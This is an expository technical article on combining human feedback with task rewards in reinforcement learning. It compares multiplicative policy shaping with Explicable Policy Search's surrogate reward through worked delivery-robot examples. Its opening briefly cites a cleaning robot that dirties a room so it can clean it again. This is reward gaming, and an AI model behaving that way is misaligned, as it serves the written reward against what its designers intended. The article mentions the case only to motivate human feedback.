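# Combining human feedback with task rewards when they disagree: policy shaping and surrogate rewards

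## The problem: one agent, two sources of guidance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total numerical reward. A designer usually writes that reward by hand. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also watches the agent and comments on its behaviour, and the agent learns from both the reward and the comments. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give two main reasons for involving a person. Hand-written rewards are often sparse, so an agent may need millions of samples even in environments that people find simple. The reward may also fail to capture what the designer meant. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning can clean a room, dirty it on purpose and clean it again.

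Policy shaping and reward shaping are two ways to combine these sources of guidance. In policy shaping, the agent derives one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the reward and another from the person's feedback, and usually multiplies their action probabilities. In reward shaping, it turns the feedback into an extra reward, adds this to the designer's reward, and learns a single policy from the sum. Researchers call the extra reward a surrogate reward when the agent learns it from feedback as a stand-in for beliefs and preferences the agent cannot observe.

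When the person's feedback and the task reward favour the same behaviour, the choice between these methods mostly affects how fast the agent learns. Sharp disagreement is harder to handle. Gong and Zhang (2022) argue in *Explicable Policy Search* that policy shaping assumes its sources are consistent, and so runs into trouble when the person's expectation conflicts with the agent's best behaviour. Whether that is a defect of the method depends a good deal on why the two sources disagree and what the feedback is for.

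### The vocabulary, at a fork in the road

A delivery robot is carrying a parcel across town. At a junction it can take a north road, which is icy, or a south road, which is sandy. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the places the robot can be), the actions available in each state, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

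A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the robot takes action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the town. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If "north" has the higher Q-value at the junction, a robot that acts only to maximize reward goes north. The task-optimal policy has the highest expected return under the true transition function and the designer's reward, called the task reward from here on.

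Gong and Zhang model the robot's task and the observer's understanding of it as two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions, starting points and discount factor. The first has the true transition function and the task reward, while the second has the transition function the observer imagines and the reward she would have written. She expects the robot to act as a roughly sensible agent would in her version. The robot has no direct access to that version, so it has to infer what it needs from her feedback.

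To say how far the robot's behaviour lies from her expectation, Gong and Zhang use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions over trajectories. If p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ when the robot acts, and q(τ) its probability in the observer's version, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log [p(τ) / q(τ)],

where the sum runs over all trajectories. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the robot always goes north and the observer thinks the roads equally likely: the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Now swap the roles, so that the robot tosses a coin and the observer is certain of north. The divergence is infinite, because half the time the robot does something she had ruled out. The order of p and q therefore matters, and in this order the heavy charge falls on behaviour that the robot shows and the observer thinks next to impossible.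 Explicability, in Explicable Policy Search, is minus this divergence, so a perfect score is 0.

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the transition function's probability for each resulting state. The two distributions can therefore differ even when the robot picks the actions the observer expected, if she is wrong about where those actions lead.

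### Why the observer and the reward disagree

If the robot turns north and the observer presses "wrong", she may simply have hit the wrong button. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) designed the method in *Policy Shaping* for errors of this kind. They assume that the person knows the right action but that noise corrupts some of her labels. The consistency of the feedback, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. With enough labels, the agent can identify the optimal action unless C is exactly one half, in which case the labels carry no information. Even a C of 0.2 is enough if the agent knows it, because the agent can reverse every label. Random slips in the person's own reasoning have much the same effect, and Gong and Zhang allow for them by treating the observer as noisily rational, meaning that she tends to choose the option she thinks is better but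 doesn't always do so.

She may instead have pressed the button she meant to press, because she thinks the robot will slide off the ice and doesn't know that it handles ice well. Gong (2022), in his dissertation *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, gives the example of a waterproof delivery robot on a campus. When it rains, a user who thinks that water will damage the robot prefers it to keep under cover. From her feedback, the robot may learn that covered areas are rewarding in themselves and keep taking covered detours in sunshine. More feedback from her would not correct this. Random errors average out over many labels, but her mistaken belief shifts the average itself, so a thousand labels would only make the robot more confident of the wrong lesson.

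The user may also know all about the robot's grip and still want it to take the south road, perhaps because the north road runs past a school. Telling her about the ice won't change her mind, because she and the designer want different things. It isn't obvious that the designer's preference should win. "Task-optimal" means optimal for the reward as written, so the robot that spreads dirt in order to clean it up is task-optimal too. But the designer may have put safety requirements into the task reward that an individual user would happily drop, which is one reason Gong and Zhang give for keeping the task reward even if the agent could estimate the user's reward perfectly.

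The robot receives the same click in all these cases. Repeated feedback helps to identify noise, since random errors are not consistent. It does little to separate a mistaken belief from a different preference, because "she thinks ice is dangerous" and "she dislikes the north road" predict the same labels at this junction. Gong and Zhang describe the two as tightly coupled in human feedback. An agent can try to learn both at once, but the number of unknowns makes that impractical in realistic settings. But in Gong's experiments on learning rewards from ratings, an agent that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct could infer preferences opposite to their real ones.

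Some systematic feedback fits none of these descriptions. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Policy Shaping*, one referee described how psychologists train a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, then only for pulling it. She has no false beliefs and wants exactly what the task requires, but her early praise goes to actions that are not optimal. Griffith and colleagues replied that such praise would guide exploration, and that the agent's own learning would take over once the praise stopped. This seems only partly convincing, because their agent subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones. If the trainer simply stops giving feedback, her early praise stays in the count, since only later "wrong" labels can cancel it.

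### Evidence about one goal, or a second goal

Griffith and colleagues treat a person's "wrong" label as a statement about whether the robot's action is optimal. On this view there is one optimal policy, and the reward and the person are both sources of information about it. When they conflict, at least one source is inaccurate, and the agent has to infer which action is optimal. It multiplies the probabilities from the two sources because that is the Bayes-optimal way to combine sources that are independent given the truth.

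Gong and Zhang want something else from the feedback. They show people pairs of short clips and ask which clip is more expected, which is a different question from which is better. Meeting the expectation then has value of its own, even where the observer is mistaken, because people who work beside a machine that keeps surprising them trust it less and the team does worse. The agent has two things to maximise:

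expected return + λ × explicability.

The reconciliation weight λ sets how much explicability counts relative to task reward. The best policy under this objective may differ from both the task-optimal policy and the one the observer expects. Gong and Zhang illustrate this with a drone that an observer expects to fly almost straight to its goal. A heavy wind she doesn't know about makes the straight path impossible. The most efficient remaining path is a wide curve, but a zigzag stays closer to the path she expected, so it looks less strange to her.

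These readings have different consequences when the robot already knows for certain that north is the better road. If feedback is evidence about the optimal policy, the robot has nothing left to learn from the observer's "wrong" and can ignore it, but if feedback expresses an objective, it still counts as much as it did before.

Comparing policy shaping with Explicable Policy Search therefore partly means comparing their aims. Griffith and colleagues judge their algorithm, Advise, by the task reward the agent collects while it learns, whereas Gong and Zhang report both task return and explicability. An agent that gives up some return to do what an observer mistakenly expects fails by the first standard but may succeed by the second. When Gong and Zhang run policy shaping for comparison, they also give it judgements about what people expected, which its designers did not intend it to use.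 It is still worth testing whether policy shaping's multiplication can make behaviour explicable, since some people may want to use it that way, but a poor result would not count against its original purpose.

### Where the second goal came from

The idea that matching people's expectations is worth some loss in task performance comes from explicable planning, a line of work in robotics that predates Explicable Policy Search by several years. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) imagine a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may well take the least effort for a robot that has trouble moving about. Their planner looks for the plan π that minimises cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_H), where π_H is the plan the person anticipates and α is a weight.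 Because nobody can observe π_H directly, they learned the distance from people's labels. Each person said which task, if any, an action seemed to serve, and a plan's explicability was the share of its actions that received a label.

They tried this with a robot that stacked blocks, some of them heavy. The robot saved effort by avoiding the heavy blocks, but this looked roundabout to anyone who could not tell the blocks apart. Thirteen people watched recordings of eight problems. The explicable plans had an average explicability of 0.98 and scored 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, compared with 0.78 and 6.92 for the plans that took the least effort. The researchers had chosen problems where the plans were likely to look odd, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday tasks.

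Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assumed instead that the planner already has a model of what the person believes about the robot. One of their examples is an autonomous car whose sharp lane change is safe, given its sensors and steering, but feels reckless to a passenger who assumes the car has the same driving skills as she does. They argue that the person's model may contain plans the robot cannot carry out, or can carry out only at very high cost, so the robot can use it as "a guide, and not an oracle". In a simulated driving test with 13 problems, ten people rated the explicable plan above the lowest-cost plan every time, and in seven of the problems the explicable plan had a higher cost. A delivery robot also followed a higher-cost plan when it carried a drink and an electronic device on separate trips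 to avoid a spill.

These planners worked in deterministic settings, where an action has one known outcome. This allows a looser definition of explicability, such as the one in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), where behaviour is explicable if it matches any of the plans the observer expects, even if she can't guess which one is coming. If she can, the behaviour is also predictable. The KL version is stricter because the robot must produce each trajectory as often as the observer expects it. A robot that always takes the road she thinks most likely therefore scores slightly below perfect if she gave the other road some chance.

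Gong and Zhang extended the idea to reinforcement learning, with chance outcomes and continuous states and actions, and allowed the observer's reward to differ from the designer's. They kept the weighted sum, with λ in place of α, because it is consistent with the earlier work and simplifies the mathematics. Those are reasonable grounds for a starting point, but they don't show that one fixed trade-off between reward and explicability suits every situation.

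### The two-route problem

The fork in the road is a test case small enough to work through by hand. The robot chooses once, north or south. The north road returns 95. The south road returns −100 in the "trap" version, where the robot gets stuck in the sand, and 90 in the "slow" version, where the sand only delays it. The observer thinks the robot slips on ice but can handle sand. In both versions, she expects it to go south with probability 0.9.

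| | Return, trap version | Return, slow version | Observer's expectation, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 95 | 95 | 0.1 |
| South road | −100 | 90 | 0.9 |

She sees only which road the robot takes, so a trajectory here is a road, and the last column gives her expected distribution over trajectories. Gong and Zhang used two simulated landscapes with the same contrast, with sand that traps the agent in one and only slows it in the other. Going south to please the observer lowers the robot's task reward by 5 in the slow version and by 195 in the trap version, and the robot cannot tell from her feedback which version it is in.

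## What multiplying two policies computes

The person supplies only "right" and "wrong" labels, so the agent must turn these into a policy before it can multiply two policies. Griffith and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule in Advise.

### From labels to a policy

Say the robot has taken the south road several times, and the observer has pressed "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If south is the optimal action, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C, so her labels together have probability C^r × (1 − C)^w. If south is not optimal, C and 1 − C change places, giving (1 − C)^r × C^w. For an agent with no prior opinion, the probability that south is optimal is the first expression divided by the sum of both. The common factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = r − w:

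P(south is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

So ten "right" and five "wrong" labels have the same effect as five "right" labels alone. The formula is easier to read as odds, which are (C / (1 − C))^Δ to 1. With C = 0.8, each net "right" label multiplies the odds by 4. One net "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, two give about 0.94, and five give about 0.999, or odds of 1,024 to 1.

This version treats each action separately. Griffith and colleagues mostly use a stronger one, which assumes that the person has a single optimal action in mind for each state. A "right" for south is then also a "wrong" for every other road, and the feedback policy becomes

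π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After rescaling, this is the same as making π_F(a) proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a). Suppose the observer has pressed "wrong" five times for north and has never seen the robot go south. The separate version puts north at 0.001 and leaves south at 0.5, since south has no labels. The single-action version puts south at 0.999.

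The stronger assumption, that each state has only one optimal action, gets more information from each click, but it fails in states with several equally good actions. One NeurIPS referee thought it too strong for that reason. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise can use either assumption, and that a person who praises two good actions in turn will still raise both above the bad ones, only more slowly. In their tests, they avoided the problem by subtracting 10 points from all but one of the optimal actions in a state.

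Advise also assumes that each label refers to the action the robot has just taken, but a slow observer's label will sometimes refer to an earlier one. When the disagreement is sharp, a more important problem is that Advise uses one value of C everywhere and treats each label as an independent draw. An observer who is wrong about ice might agree with the optimal policy 95% of the time on ordinary streets and 5% of the time at icy junctions. Her average agreement can be high even though almost all her labels at the fork are wrong.

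Her five labels against north then come from one belief, so they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Advise counts them as five and gives south a probability of 0.999. An agent could instead allow a one-in-ten chance that she has this junction backwards, in addition to the usual random slips. After the same five labels, it would give south a probability of about 0.90, and further labels would never raise that above 0.9. Lowering C does not cap the probability in this way. With C = 0.55, the agent still reaches 0.999, but after 35 labels instead of five.

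### When multiplication is the right rule

The other policy, π_R, comes from the task reward. Griffith and colleagues learn it with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value where ordinary Q-learning keeps a single estimate. The agent draws a value for each action from its distribution, notes which action came out highest, and repeats this many times. If north wins 900 draws out of 1,000, π_R(north) is 0.9. Both π_R(a) and π_F(a) therefore estimate the probability that a is the optimal action, and Advise combines them as

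π ∝ π_R × π_F.

To see why this is sensible, write R for the rewards the robot has collected and F for the observer's labels. If R and F are independent once we fix which action is optimal, Bayes' rule gives

P(a is optimal | R, F) ∝ P(a is optimal | R) × P(a is optimal | F) / P(a is optimal).

If all actions are equally likely to be optimal beforehand, the last term is the same for each action and drops out, leaving the product. Suppose the rewards give north a probability of 0.9 and the labels give it 0.8. The product is 0.72 for north and 0.02 for south, so after normalising, north has a probability of about 0.97. Averaging would give 0.85, which is too low because two independent sources that both favour north should make the agent more confident than either does alone.

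Another referee objected that multiplication gives the person and the reward equal weight even if one of them is unreliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that the distributions already reflect reliability. If C is close to one half, π_F is nearly flat, and multiplying by it barely changes the result. This answer holds as long as C accurately describes the person's errors. It doesn't help with the observer above, whose π_F is sharply peaked on the wrong road.

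The two sources can also fail to be independent of each other. If the observer presses "wrong" because she just saw the robot skid and lose points, π_R already reflects that skid, and the product counts it twice. In ordinary use this is probably a minor problem, since it makes the agent overconfident without changing which action it prefers.

The condition that both sources estimate the same thing matters more here. If the observer's labels describe what she expected, as Gong and Zhang's do, the agent multiplies the chance that north is optimal by the chance that she expected north. It can still rescale the products into a policy, but they are no longer the probability of anything in particular, so we have to judge the policy by how it behaves.

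### The (0.5, 0.5) argument

To test policy shaping, Gong and Zhang learned one policy from the task reward and another from simulated human judgements of which behaviour was more expected, then multiplied the two. They learned the first with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness. Policy shaping did badly in the landscape where sand traps the agent, which Gong and Zhang explain with a small calculation. If one policy is (0.1, 0.9) and the other (0.9, 0.1), their product is always (0.5, 0.5), "irrespective of the λ used", so the combined policy favours neither action.

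The arithmetic is right for a plain product. Both entries come to 0.09, and rescaling makes them equal. It stays right if both policies carry the same exponent, since 0.09^k equals 0.09^k for any k. But a weight that changes the balance between two policies has to act on them unequally. Suppose the agent uses

π ∝ π_1 × π_2^λ,

with π_1 = (0.1, 0.9) and π_2 = (0.9, 0.1). The odds in favour of the first action are then 9^(λ−1) to 1. With λ = 2 the result is (0.9, 0.1), and with λ = 0.5 it is (0.25, 0.75). So λ does matter once it appears in the formula. The product that Gong and Zhang tested contained no such weight, and their appendix concedes that one "may arguably be used in policy shaping to achieve a similar reconciliation effect".

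In the next sentence of their appendix, Gong and Zhang nevertheless call policy shaping "fundamentally ill-posed", and therefore much less robust, when expected and optimal behaviour differ significantly. The (0.5, 0.5) example is weak support for this. When two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a fact, being undecided is the correct response. The product also doesn't always end in a tie. If one policy gives north 0.99 and the other gives south 0.9, the result is about 0.92 for north.

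An undecided robot that tosses a coin at the fork still loses an average of 2.5 points in the slow version and 97.5 in the trap version, compared with always going north. An agent could reduce this loss by gathering more information before it commits, but the product alone doesn't make it do so.

A better case for calling the problem "ill-posed" uses the word's usual mathematical sense. A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes little when the data change little. If two policies are each certain of a different road, every entry in their product is zero, so it can't be rescaled into a policy. If they are almost certain, the product can be rescaled, but the result depends on very small probabilities. Suppose the task policy gives south a probability of 0.001. If the observer's policy gives north 0.01, the combined policy goes north about 91% of the time,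 but if it gives north 0.0001, the combined policy goes south about 91% of the time. Someone watching only the observer's policy would be unlikely to notice the difference, and a learning algorithm has very little data for estimating such rare choices.

Multiplying policies causes another problem when actions are continuous. Many algorithms represent a policy as a bell curve over, say, the steering angle. Multiplying a curve centred on "left" by an equally wide one centred on "right" gives a narrower curve centred on "straight ahead", which neither policy recommended. In Gong and Zhang's landscapes, the ground between the two roads is impassable, so this effect could easily have contributed to the poor result, though they do not say whether it did.

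### What a policy leaves out

Suppose the agent's policy in the two-route problem gives north a probability of 0.9 in both versions, although going south loses 5 points in the slow version and 195 in the trap version. The observer's policy gives south 0.9 in both. The product therefore gives each route 0.5 in both versions. Unequal exponents change these probabilities, but they are still the same in both versions. If the observer's policy is squared, for instance, the robot goes south 90% of the time, even though this loses only 5 points in the slow version and leaves the robot stuck in the sand in the trap version.

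This is a more serious problem than the tie. The agent could reasonably defer to the observer in the slow version and overrule her in the trap version, but no exponent fixed in advance can do both, because the task side contributes only the number 0.9 in both versions. The Q-values included the size of the loss, but the agent discarded that information when it converted them into a policy.

How much information about the size of the difference in Q-values is lost depends on how the agent made its policy. A soft-optimal policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q / T), where T is the temperature, so the odds between two roads depend on the difference in their Q-values. If T is about 2.28, the difference of 5 in the slow version gives north a probability of 0.9. At the same temperature, the difference of 195 in the trap version makes the odds for north roughly 10^37 to 1. Multiplying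 by the observer's 9 to 1 odds for south now produces a tie in the slow version and near-certainty for north in the trap version. This is much closer to what one would want.

The agent's policy therefore cannot be 0.9 in both versions if it is soft-optimal with one fixed temperature. It can be if the agent adjusts its temperature to keep its randomness near a target, as some versions of soft actor-critic do. It can also be 0.9 in both versions partway through training with Bayesian Q-learning, where π_R(north) is the probability that north is better by any amount. With enough experience, this probability approaches 1 in both versions, usually sooner when the gap is larger, but the size of the gap has no other effect.

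The same omission can hurt Advise even when the human feedback and the reward are evidence about the same question. Suppose the combined evidence gives south a 0.9 chance of being optimal. South beats north by 5 if it is optimal and loses to north by 195 if it isn't. Taking south therefore has an expected loss of 15 relative to north, but an agent that follows the product takes it nine times out of ten.

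### Separate plans for a shared future

Soft-optimal policies with a fixed temperature solve the problem for a single choice because they preserve how much better one action is than another. When the agent makes several choices in a row, there is another error, which comes from how it calculated the Q-values.

Multiplying two soft-optimal policies is the same as adding their Q-values, because exp(Q₁/T) × exp(Q₂/T) = exp((Q₁ + Q₂)/T). Consider a robot that learns separate Q-values for two rewards, the task reward and a reward that represents the observer's wishes. It can take street X or street Z. Street X earns 6 under each reward, whatever happens next. Street Z leads to a second junction, where turning left earns 8 under the task reward and 0 under the observer's reward, and turning right earns the reverse. Rewards are not discounted.

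| | Task reward | Observer's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, as learned separately | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Z, as learned separately | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Z, then left | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Z, then right | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Q-learning on the task reward alone gives Z a value of 8, because a robot that maximizes only that reward turns left. Q-learning on the observer's reward alone also gives Z a value of 8, because a robot that maximizes only her reward turns right. Each value is correct for a robot with one goal. Their sum is 16, so the robot chooses Z over X, but at the second junction it can collect only 8, less than the 12 it would have collected on street X.

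The two policies agree at the junction where the agent makes its mistake. At a temperature of 1, each picks Z with probability 0.88, and their product picks it with probability 0.98. They conflict at the next junction, so an agent that compared their action probabilities at the current one would find no disagreement.

The example requires two different rewards. If both sources indicate the same optimal policy, as Advise assumes, a good first move for one is also good for the other. The error arises when someone multiplies policies to serve two different goals.

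Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem long before policy shaping. In their design, each subagent has its own reward and sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. They saw advantages in this over designs where subagents only recommend actions, as two policies do. But if each subagent uses ordinary Q-learning, the whole agent behaves suboptimally.

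Their remedy was a different learning algorithm, Sarsa. Q-learning updates an action's value as if the learner's own best action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. If the arbitrator always turns left on street Z, Sarsa gives Z a value of 8 for the task and 0 for the observer. The sum is 8, so the robot goes back to street X. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches the global optimum when every subagent uses Sarsa.

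The reason is simple enough to state exactly. If every component evaluates the same policy π, then

Q^π(s, a) = w₁Q₁^π(s, a) + w₂Q₂^π(s, a),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two rewards. An expected sum is the sum of the expectations, as *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) sets out for any number of components. Q-learning can work too if each component's update uses the action that is best for the total. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot controller trained in this way, with a separate map of Q-values for each part of the reward. Addition is harmless in both cases, since the components share one future.

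Without a shared future, the weighted sum of separately optimal Q-values can overestimate the true optimal value for the combined reward but never underestimate it. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) shows this for any positive weights. It holds because no single policy can do better on either reward than a policy that pursues that reward alone. An equal overestimate for every action wouldn't affect the agent's choice, but the overestimate is largest for actions that lead to later conflict, so the agent tends to enter conflicts it could have avoided.

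### Agents that get stuck

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, found a worse consequence. They call the separate learners advisors, and say that an advisor plans egocentrically when it calculates its Q-values as if it will control all later actions. In their simplest example, an agent can go to one of two goals, either of which ends the run, or stay where it is. Suppose each advisor values a different goal at 10 and the other at nothing, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying is worth 9 to each advisor, because it delays the goal by only one step. Summed over both advisors, staying is worth 18 and going to either goal is worth 10, so the agent stays. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the agent never reaches a goal.

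Policies made from these values behave in the same way. At a temperature of 1, each policy moves toward its own goal with a probability of about 0.73, stays put with a probability of about 0.27, and almost never moves toward the other goal. Their product stays put with a probability above 0.999, although either policy alone would have got the robot moving. A delivery robot that can wait at a fork could fail like this, and an onlooker might well mistake the waiting for caution.

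Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between food and water, but note that breaking the tie at random would save the donkey. It doesn't help an agent in an attractor, because staying put has a strictly higher total than any other action. The agent may also wander indefinitely among a set of similar states without finishing anything.

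They also proved that attractors cannot occur if no action is worse for any advisor than wasting a turn. This condition holds for some scheduling problems, where work on one job does not set back another. It fails in navigation tasks, such as a delivery robot's, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another.

To test this in practice, Laroche and colleagues used Pac-Boy, a small game in which a character collects fruit in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. They gave one advisor to each possible fruit position. With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the character went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because each step of delay now removes more than half of a fruit's value to its advisor. However, a low discount factor also makes distant fruit nearly worthless,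 and this version played much worse when they added a little noise to the rewards.

Their own method, empathic planning, has each advisor evaluate the policy the whole agent follows, much as Sarsa does. It converges to the global optimum if every advisor observes the full state. It also did well in the maze, where the advisors observed only part of the state, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

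Keeping separate values can still make sense, because a method with a known bias may beat one that the agent cannot learn properly in the time available. In another of their tests, on a five-by-five grid with five fruits, a neural network trained on 1,000 examples performed better when it learned egocentric values than when it learned the true optimal ones, because the egocentric values were simpler. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Russell and Zimdars' result and adds that decomposing a reward has worked well empirically.

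### How large the error can be

If the combined values are always too high, it would help to know by how much. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give a bound for two soft-optimal policies. They average the Q-values where the examples above added them, which halves the totals, and show that

Q_average ≥ Q_optimal ≥ Q_average − C*.

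Here Q_optimal is the true soft-optimal value for the averaged reward. C*, which is unrelated to feedback consistency, adds up the disagreement between the two policies in future states, along the path where they disagree most. Haarnoja and colleagues measure this disagreement with the Rényi divergence of order ½, which, unlike the related KL divergence, doesn't depend on the order of the policies. For policies p and q it is −2 log Σ √(p(a)q(a)), summed over actions. It is zero if the policies are equal and grows as they overlap less.

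Another bound limits how much the agent loses by following the combined policy. It depends on how much the two policies disagree in the states that the combined policy visits. Haarnoja and colleagues expect these bounds to be quite loose, but they still help show when multiplication is safe. The divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for them. Highly random policies overlap more and combine better.

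The experiments are consistent with this. In a simulated task, one policy pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another pushed it to a given vertical position, each regardless of the other coordinate. Across three targets, the combined policy left the cylinder about 0.09 to 0.15 from the target, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the joint task. Haarnoja and colleagues then trained one policy for a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle in all ten trials and stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy alone never stacked them. The combined policy stacked the blocks and avoided the obstacle in all ten trials.

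These good results for multiplying policies come from compatible goals. There is a path that stacks the blocks and misses the obstacle, and there is a point on the table with both the right coordinates. A delivery robot's task might also be compatible with its user's wish that it slow down near people. But if the user wants the south road when the task calls for the north road, the goals conflict, and the bound allows a large error without proving that one will occur.

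Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, went from bounding the error to removing it. They call the additive rule "compositional optimism", since it assumes that the agent can collect both returns at once. Their correction is exact. If b is the weight on one reward and 1 − b the weight on the other, then

Q_optimal = b Q₁ + (1 − b) Q₂ − C_b,

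where C_b accumulates the future divergence between the policies. For a choice followed by one last decision, as on street Z, and with no discounting, it is −T log Σ π₁(a)^b π₂(a)^(1−b), with the sum running over the actions at the second junction.

In the street example, with equal weights and a temperature of 1, the average of the separate values is 8 for Z and 6 for X. At the second junction, the task policy turns left and the observer's turns right, each with a probability of 0.9997. The two policies hardly overlap there, so the correction for Z is about 3.3. This lowers Z to 4.7, below X, which needs no correction because nothing follows it. The 4.7 is made up of 4, which is half of the 8 points that Z really earns, and 0.7, which is the bonus that a soft-optimal agent receives for being free to turn either way.

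Hunt and colleagues also examined a more cautious rule, which calculates how each existing policy would score on the combined reward and uses the highest score. On street Z, either policy would collect a total of 8, so this rule also favors X. But it scores each move as if the agent would follow one of the existing policies afterward, so it can miss a compromise that takes several steps to carry out. Across their tests, in small discrete problems and simulated continuous control, the exact correction performed at least as well as the alternatives.

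The agent has to learn the correction as an extra function that depends on the weight b, and this becomes much harder with more than two rewards. The theorem also requires both policies to be soft-optimal under the same transition function. An observer who thinks that the robot slips on ice has planned with a different transition function, so a correction based on the behaviour she expects need not give the best policy for the reward she has in mind. Sarsa and empathic planning are also hard to apply here, because they need a value for each move that accounts for what the combined agent will do next. A person who clicks "wrong" at the fork is very unlikely to have worked out that value, and a finished policy learned from her clicks doesn't contain it.

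## What a surrogate reward computes

An agent can add another reward to its task reward before it plans, but it cannot add a finished policy this way. Gong and Zhang's Explicable Policy Search starts from the objective in the first section, return plus λ times explicability, and rewrites explicability as a reward for each step. The agent then learns one policy to maximize the total reward.

### From a divergence to a reward

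Let T_A be the true transition function and π the robot's policy. T_H is the transition function the observer imagines, and π_H is the policy she expects. The robot has to maximise

E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] − λ D(p‖q),

where p and q are the robot's and the observer's distributions over trajectories. A trajectory's probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. The starting state is equally likely in both versions and cancels, which leaves

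log [p(τ) / q(τ)] = Σ (log T_A + log π − log T_H − log π_H).

The divergence is the average of this sum over the robot's own trajectories. The return is an average over the same trajectories, so the robot can treat each log term as part of that step's reward.

The terms with an H belong to the observer. Gong and Zhang combine them into the surrogate reward,

u_H = log T_H(s'|s, a) + log π_H(a|s),

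where s' is the next state. It measures how likely she thought it was that the robot would choose this action and that the action would lead here. At the fork, where she sees only which road the robot takes, u_H is log 0.9, or about −0.11, for south and log 0.1, or about −2.30, for north.

The other terms belong to the robot and its surroundings. Averaged over actions, −log π is the entropy of the policy, H_π, which measures how random the policy is. It is 0 for a robot that always goes north and log 2 for one that tosses a coin. Averaged over next states, −log T_A is the entropy of the environment, H_T, which measures how unpredictable the result of an action is. The final objective is to maximise

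E[Σ γ^t (r + λ(u_H + H_T + H_π))].

Discounting the λ terms by γ^t is an approximation that lets the agent treat them like ordinary rewards. The KL divergence weights early and late surprises equally, but in the final objective, with γ = 0.99, a surprise 100 steps ahead has only 37% of the weight of one now.

Subtracting a KL divergence from the reward is common in reinforcement learning. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it to keep an agent close to a reference policy that contains prior knowledge about good solutions. Both policies act in the same world, so the transition terms cancel and only the difference between the policies remains, as a derivation in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) shows. In Explicable Policy Search, the transition terms remain because the observer may be wrong about where an action leads.

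### The same answer for a single decision

Suppose the robot decides once and the observer sees only what it chose. There is no environment entropy to consider, and the robot maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_H(a)].

Define a target policy π*(a) = π_H(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives λ log Z − λ D(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on what the robot does, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. The solution is therefore

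π ∝ π_H × exp(r/λ).

The second factor is an unnormalized soft-optimal policy for the task reward with temperature λ. An agent that learns this policy from the task reward and multiplies it by π_H gets the same result as Explicable Policy Search. So for a single decision, policy shaping is no more ill-posed than the surrogate method, provided that the agent's own policy has temperature λ.

With λ = 4 in the slow version of the two-route problem, the observer's odds of 9 to 1 for south are multiplied by exp(−5/4), about 0.29. That leaves odds of 2.58 to 1, so the robot goes south with probability about 0.72. In the trap version, also with λ = 4, the multiplier is exp(−195/4), and the probability of going south is about 6 in 10²¹. The table shows the score (return plus 4 times explicability) for this policy and the two obvious alternatives.

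| Behaviour | Explicability | Score, trap version | Score, slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | −2.30 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Always south | −0.11 | −100.4 | 89.6 |
| South with probability 0.72 | −0.13 | −46.0 | 90.9 |

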